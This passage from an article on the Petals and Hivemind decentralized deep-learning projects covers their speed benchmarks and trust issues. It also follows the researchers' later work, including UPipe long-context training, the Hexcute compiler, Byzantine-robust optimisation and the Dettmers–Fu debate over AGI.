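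BLOOM's accuracy hardly changed with 8-bit weights, averaging 70.3 percent over three standard tests, compared with 70.1 percent with 16-bit weights. Generating a single text became about 5 percent slower on the same hardware. Petals also used Dettmers's block-wise method to compress the numbers passed between servers, which halved the traffic. The 2023 experiments with Llama 2, Meta's model with 70 billion parameters, used a 4-bit format from Dettmers's later work.

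#### Speed compared with offloading

The usual way to run a large model on cheap hardware was offloading, which is slow because the computer must copy the whole model to the graphics card for every token. At 8 bits per parameter, BLOOM takes up 176 GB. A very fast internal connection carries 32 GB per second, so each token takes at least 5.5 seconds. In Petals, the weights stay where they are, and only about 14,000 numbers per token travel from one server to the next. After compression they take up roughly 14 KB, which even a home connection can carry quickly.

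The table gives speeds for one user writing a short text, except where it says otherwise.

| Model and servers | Network | Petals, tokens per second | Offloading, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 T4s | 1 Gbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 2.29 | 0.139 |
| Llama 2, 3 T4s | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.57 | 0.139 |
| BLOOM, 3 A100s | 1 Gbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 1.71 | 0.0495 |
| BLOOM, 10 RTX 3090s, 10 users at once | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 0.34 per user | 0.0427 |
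| BLOOM, 14 servers in Europe and North America | Real internet connections | 0.83 | 0.18 (theoretical best) |

The 14 servers belonged to individuals and university labs, and four of them were behind firewalls. They still ran BLOOM more than four times as fast as offloading could in theory. At 0.83 tokens per second, a 100-token reply would take about two minutes, which is usable but slow for a chat.

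Offloading did much better when a user had many texts to process in parallel, because each transfer of the weights then served the whole batch. The 14 real servers processed 179 tokens per second, slightly more than offloading's theoretical 170. When ten users shared the RTX 3090s over the slow network, each got 17 tokens per second, compared with 109 for offloading.

Petals also supported fine-tuning. Adjusting all of BLOOM's weights would take almost 3 TB of graphics memory, so users instead trained a small set of extra parameters kept on their own computers. Because the servers' weights never changed, several people could adapt the same model to different tasks at the same time.

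#### Privacy and trust

Whoever runs a server that holds the first blocks of the model can work out the user's text from the numbers the server receives. Borzunov and colleagues advised people with sensitive data to use only servers they trusted or to set up a private network.

Servers could also return false results. Borzunov had worked on catching false gradients in 2021, but Petals had no comparable protection for inference. In 2022 the team suggested that servers could put down a deposit and lose it if somebody proved their output wrong. In 2023 Borzunov and colleagues proposed validators that would send test requests disguised as ordinary ones and ban servers that failed. They said a client could also send its data through two separate chains of servers and compare the answers. They wrote that users got the same correctness guarantees as on their own machines, but this is true only if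 the servers are honest.

Users did not have to run a server in return, so demand could outgrow supply. Both papers suggested rewarding server owners with points they could spend on faster service.

### Who worked on Petals

Borzunov's role grew over time. Borzunov worked on authentication for DeDLOC, was an equal contributor to the secure-training paper and the image model, and is first author and contact for both Petals papers.

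The 2022 paper marks Borzunov, Dmitry Baranchuk, Dettmers, Ryabinin and Belkada as equal contributors. The other authors are Artem Chumachenko, Pavel Samygin and Raffel. All eight also wrote the 2023 paper, which has no equal-contribution marks, so Borzunov being listed first there is better evidence of a leading role. Unlike the DeDLOC paper, neither paper describes who did what, so the other authors' roles are harder to establish.

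Baranchuk worked at Yandex, and Samygin was at the Yandex School of Data Analysis. Belkada was at Hugging Face and ENS Paris-Saclay in 2022 and had a clear technical link to the project as a co-author of the 8-bit method. Chumachenko was at Yandex in 2022 and at a company called Neiro.ai by the time of the 2023 paper, which lists Chumachenko third instead of sixth. Hivemind's software citation includes Chumachenko and Samygin among its ten authors, but not Baranchuk, Belkada or Raffel.

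Raffel, at Hugging Face, had written an essay in 2021 calling on researchers to build models the way programmers build open-source software. The 2022 paper cites it in a passage on letting users share their fine-tuned additions and track model versions. Raffel may have influenced that part of the project, though the citation alone doesn't prove it.

### Ryabinin's thesis

Ryabinin received a doctorate from HSE in July 2023. His thesis, *Методы и проблемы децентрализованного глубинного обучения* ("Methods and problems of decentralized deep learning" on HSE University's *Max Ryabinin* page), consists of an introduction and summary followed by three papers: the 2020 paper with Gusev, *Moshpit SGD* and the DeDLOC paper. It does not include SWARM or Petals.

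In the introduction, Ryabinin explained why the research had turned to data-parallel training after 2020. Even a model with experts in every layer has some parts that all peers must share, such as the gating function, so the peers still need a reliable way to average them. With lower-precision numbers and shared weights, a model might also fit on a consumer graphics card but still need more computation than one person could supply. Ryabinin added that the methods would suit preemptible cloud machines, which often cost half or a third as much as ordinary ones.

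## Where the researchers went and what they work on, 2023 to 2026

Ryabinin moved from Yandex Research to Together AI, an American company that rents out computing power and runs and customizes open AI models. He had already written a paper with three of its founders, Ce Zhang, Percy Liang and Christopher Ré, according to the publication list on Together AI's *Together Research* page. The paper was on FlexGen, which runs a large language model on a single graphics card using an improved form of offloading, the approach that the Petals team had used as its main comparison.

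Ryabinin's home page lists him as a distinguished research scientist at Together AI. In June 2025 he shared the announcement of a video about SWARM that still introduced him that way. By 2026, according to the AI Engineer conference's speaker page, he was vice president of model shaping and had helped to lead the company's engineering and research in Amsterdam.

Model shaping is Together AI's term for adapting a finished model to a particular use. Its methods include fine-tuning, quantization and distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The company writes in a job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Post-Training*, that the team builds services for developers who want to choose an open model and improve it with their own data. Petals had also offered fine-tuning, but on volunteers' machines.

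### Untied Ulysses

*Untied Ulysses* (Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues, 2026), one of Ryabinin's recent papers, describes UPipe, a method for training models on very long texts. The researchers used it to train Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on sequences of five million tokens with eight H100s, Nvidia data-center cards with 80 GB of memory each. All four authors work at Together AI, and Ryabinin is listed last. They presented the method at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

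The difficulty comes from attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the earlier ones. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and the more closely a key matches, the more of its token's value goes into the result. Each layer does this many times in parallel with different weights. Each of these computations is called a head, and Llama3-8B has 32 per layer.

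For millions of tokens, the queries, keys and values fill up a card's memory. An earlier method, DeepSpeed-Ulysses, gives each card a slice of the text. A head needs the whole text, however, so the cards trade data before computing attention. With four heads and two cards, the first card ends up with heads 0 and 1 for the whole text, and the second with heads 2 and 3. Afterwards they trade the results back. For this, each card needs approximately

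12 · (S / C) · H · d bytes

where *S* is the number of tokens, *C* the number of cards, *H* the number of heads and *d* the number of values per token in each head. The 12 comes from three arrays (queries, keys and values) at 2 bytes per number, plus equally large buffers for the trade.

UPipe processes *U* heads at a time and reuses the same memory for the next *U*, which replaces *H* with *U* in the formula. In the example, the two cards first process heads 0 and 1, one each, and then heads 2 and 3. The smallest possible *U* is the number of cards. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, has 64 heads, so eight cards process them in eight rounds and need an eighth of the memory. With a million tokens and 128 values per head, that is about 1.5 GB per card instead of 12.3 GB.

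Modern models save memory by letting several heads share keys and values. Llama3-8B has only 8 sets of keys and values, each shared by four query heads. If the cards took the heads in order, they would send the same keys and values repeatedly. Ghadia and colleagues therefore have the cards first send one query head for each set, together with all 8 sets of keys and values. In the next three rounds, the cards send only queries.

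The remaining savings came from existing techniques. The software recomputed some intermediate results during the backward pass, as the experts in the 2020 design had done, and moved others to the server's ordinary memory. The table compares UPipe's speed on Llama3-8B with that of DeepSpeed-Ulysses and of FPDT, a rival method that divides the text into chunks and keeps most of them in ordinary memory.

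| Tokens in the text | DeepSpeed-Ulysses, tokens per second per card | FPDT | UPipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512,000 | 879 | 621 | 867 |
| 1 million | 475 | 382 | 473 |
| 3 million | 162 | 153 | 166 |
| 4 million | Out of memory | 120 | 126 |
| 5 million | – | Failed | 98 |

UPipe ran at about the same speed as DeepSpeed-Ulysses but could handle longer texts. It also handled texts 25 percent longer than FPDT could, though this may reflect a limit in FPDT's software rather than its method. At four million tokens, FPDT used less memory on each card than UPipe, 51 GB compared with 62 GB, but it would not run on anything longer.

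Training at this length is also slow. At 98 tokens per second per card, eight cards need almost two hours for one training step on a single text of five million tokens. UPipe does not reduce the amount of attention computation, which grows with the square of the text's length and already took up 96 percent of the time at three million tokens.

Ghadia and colleagues trained the model for 1,000 steps on texts of 128,000 tokens to check that it still learned normally. Its error stayed within 0.7 percent of the error with DeepSpeed-Ulysses, as expected, because both methods do the same calculation. At five million tokens they measured speed and memory use, but did not test whether a model learns to use that much text.

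### Data centers and the open internet

UPipe could not run on volunteers' PCs because its eight cards exchange data in every layer, over links inside the server that carry 900 GB per second. The slower connections in the Petals tests carried 100 megabits per second, tens of thousands of times less. UPipe also doesn't need the fault tolerance central to Hivemind, because all eight cards sit in one machine.

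"Decentralized training" can now also mean splitting one very large training run among a company's own data centers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes this approach, which companies such as Microsoft and Google are planning, from training over the internet. Ten one-gigawatt sites, for example, could do the work of a single 10-gigawatt site that would be hard to supply with power.

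Ryabinin has continued to speak about decentralized training. In 2025 he gave a keynote, which ICLR lists as *Keynote #4*, at a workshop on modular, collaborative and decentralized deep learning. In July of that year he wrote on X that getting a paper on decentralized training into a top conference "can be quite tough", because many reviewers don't know why anyone would want to train this way and the standard experiments leave out the problems that the research is meant to solve. He was glad that the companies Pluralis and Prime Intellect were publishing at major conferences anyway, and thought that preparing a submission makes researchers more rigorous.

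He was responding to Alexander Long of Pluralis, who had estimated that even a strong paper without flaws has only about a 50 percent chance of acceptance. Some of the difficulty is therefore common to the whole field. The NeurIPS reviewers' doubts about the 2020 paper support Ryabinin's second point, but the conferences accepted that paper and several of its successors, so good work could overcome the obstacle.

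### Pekhimenko and CentML

Pekhimenko, who had co-written *Moshpit SGD* and supervised the systems design of DeDLOC, co-founded CentML in March 2022 with two doctoral students, Shang (Sam) Wang and Anand Jayarajan. CentML made software that helped AI models run faster and more cheaply on the chips a customer already had. The software included a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip.

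CentML raised $30.9 million, some of it from Nvidia, which joined a $27 million funding round in October 2023. On 27 June 2025, Hemmadi reported that Nvidia had bought the company (*Nvidia has acquired Canadian AI startup CentML*, 2025). Pekhimenko became a senior director for AI software at Nvidia, and at least 15 engineers also moved there. According to BetaKit's *Nvidia acquires Canadian AI efficiency startup CentML* (2025), the price was not disclosed. CentML told customers that its services would end on 17 July.

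Pekhimenko has kept his academic posts. The Vector Institute's *Gennady Pekhimenko* page lists him as a faculty member there and an associate professor at the University of Toronto. He gave both affiliations, along with Nvidia, on a paper about Hexcute, a compiler for graphics-card programs. These programs divide an array of numbers among many small threads of work. For example, a 4 by 8 array might be split among eight threads, with four numbers each. Programmers call this assignment a layout, and a bad layout makes the threads wait for memory or copy data back and forth.

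*Hexcute* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiler that works out layouts by itself. It starts from the most demanding operations, derives which layouts the chip's instructions allow, and applies those requirements to the rest of the program. If several versions are possible, it estimates how long each would take and picks the fastest. Programs written for it were 1.27 to 7.94 times shorter than those written with CUTLASS, Nvidia's toolkit for writing such code by hand, and about as fast as those in standard libraries.

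Hexcute's biggest gains involved mixture-of-experts layers and mixed numerical precision, both familiar from Hivemind. For layers that combine the two, its code ran on average 6.46 times as fast as code from Triton, a widely used alternative. Complete models ran at most 2.6 times as fast, because these layers are only part of the computation.

### Gorbunov at MBZUAI

Gorbunov is an assistant professor of statistics and data science at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, where he was previously a postdoctoral fellow and then a research scientist. Of the main figures, he has stayed closest to the mathematics of the 2021 papers. The university's *Eduard Gorbunov* page lists Byzantine failures among his research areas. He also co-wrote an ICLR 2025 paper that analyzes methods in which machines take several steps alone before exchanging results, as in *Moshpit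 SGD*.

His NeurIPS 2024 paper with Grigory Malinovsky and others deals with a problem that any volunteer project would face. Most Byzantine-tolerant methods assume that honest machines are in the majority in every round. If only some of the machines take part each time, this assumption can fail by chance. For example, if 5 of 20 machines are malicious and each round uses four chosen at random, at least three of the four will be malicious in about 3 percent of rounds.

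Their remedy was to have each machine report how its gradient has changed since the last step, and to clip that change to a maximum size before using it. This limits the damage attackers can do in a round they dominate, and later rounds with an honest majority can repair it.

### Dettmers and the dispute over AGI

Dettmers became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Many programmers know Dettmers for bitsandbytes, a library that makes the 8-bit and 4-bit methods available in PyTorch. At Ai2, Dettmers has worked on SERA, a family of open coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks by themselves.

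In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers argued that people who believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, neglect the physical side of computing. A chip has to fetch data as well as calculate with it, and fetching takes more time and energy the farther the data must travel. Dettmers thought that chip designers had already made most of the big improvements available to them, while each further step in AI needed a much larger increase in computing than the one before. Dettmers therefore expected progress to slow down before it reached AGI.

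Dan Fu, who like Ryabinin is a vice president at Together AI, replied a week later. He leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics cards. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), Fu mainly argued that current AI software leaves much of the chips' power unused, and that designing software and hardware together could bring the next tenfold gain in performance.

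Fu's argument works even if Dettmers is right about chips. If a training run uses a fifth of a chip's theoretical speed, software that doubled this would halve the training time on the same hardware. In this example, software could speed up training by at most a factor of five unless the models or the chips changed too. The two therefore disagree mostly about how much improvement is still possible and whether it is enough for AGI. CentML had built its business on the same unused capacity. UPipe is a modest example of getting more out of existing cards, although it saves memory and hardly any time.

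AI improved quickly in 2026, especially in mathematics and programming. That counts against the expectation that hardware limits would soon stop progress, and it fits Fu's view better. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the improvement could have come from more chips or better training methods as well as from better use of each chip. Results in mathematics and programming also don't show that AI can do everything people do, including physical work.

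Dettmers and Fu are much closer on present uses of AI. They appeared together on the PodRocket episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where, according to the episode notes, Dettmers urged listeners to use agents "or be left behind". A guide he had published in January 2026 had the same theme. Fu compared using agents to managing interns, who need clear context, tasks of a manageable size and someone to check their work.

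### Other co-authors

Artem Chumachenko, a co-author of both Petals papers, seems to have followed Ryabinin to Together AI. Plushcap, an index of company blogs, names both in the five-person byline of a Together AI post from November 2024.

Others have continued to publish with Yandex Research. Dmitry Baranchuk, another Petals co-author, and Artem Babenko, who had reviewed the 2020 paper for the team, worked together on a faster way to generate images. Their model starts at low resolution and raises it over a few steps, so the early steps need less computation. Yandex Research lists this work in *Papers accepted to ICLR 2026*.

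Anton Sinitsin, who ran image-recognition experiments for DeDLOC, co-wrote a paper on Hogwild! Inference that appears in Yandex Research's *Papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025*. Hogwild! Inference speeds up a language model by having several copies work on the same problem at once. Each copy has access to what the others have written so far through a shared store of attention results, and the copies divide the work themselves. Ryabinin has a paper on the same list about AutoJudge, another method for speeding up language models.

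Borzunov and Diskin last published on decentralized training with Ryabinin and Dettmers in the 2023 SWARM paper, which listed Borzunov and Diskin's affiliations as HSE and Yandex.

### The code and its later users

Learning@home still maintains Hivemind and released its latest version in January 2026. The company Prime Intellect built OpenDiLoCo, its 2024 software for training across distant sites, on top of Hivemind. OpenDiLoCo uses a Google DeepMind method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. This needs far less network traffic than averaging after every batch, as DeDLOC did, but the copies diverge between averages.

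Gensyn, another company in the field, draws on the team's original motive in *GPT@home*, its article on why training should be decentralized. It quotes Ryabinin as saying that the need for costly hardware "weighs heavily on the research community".
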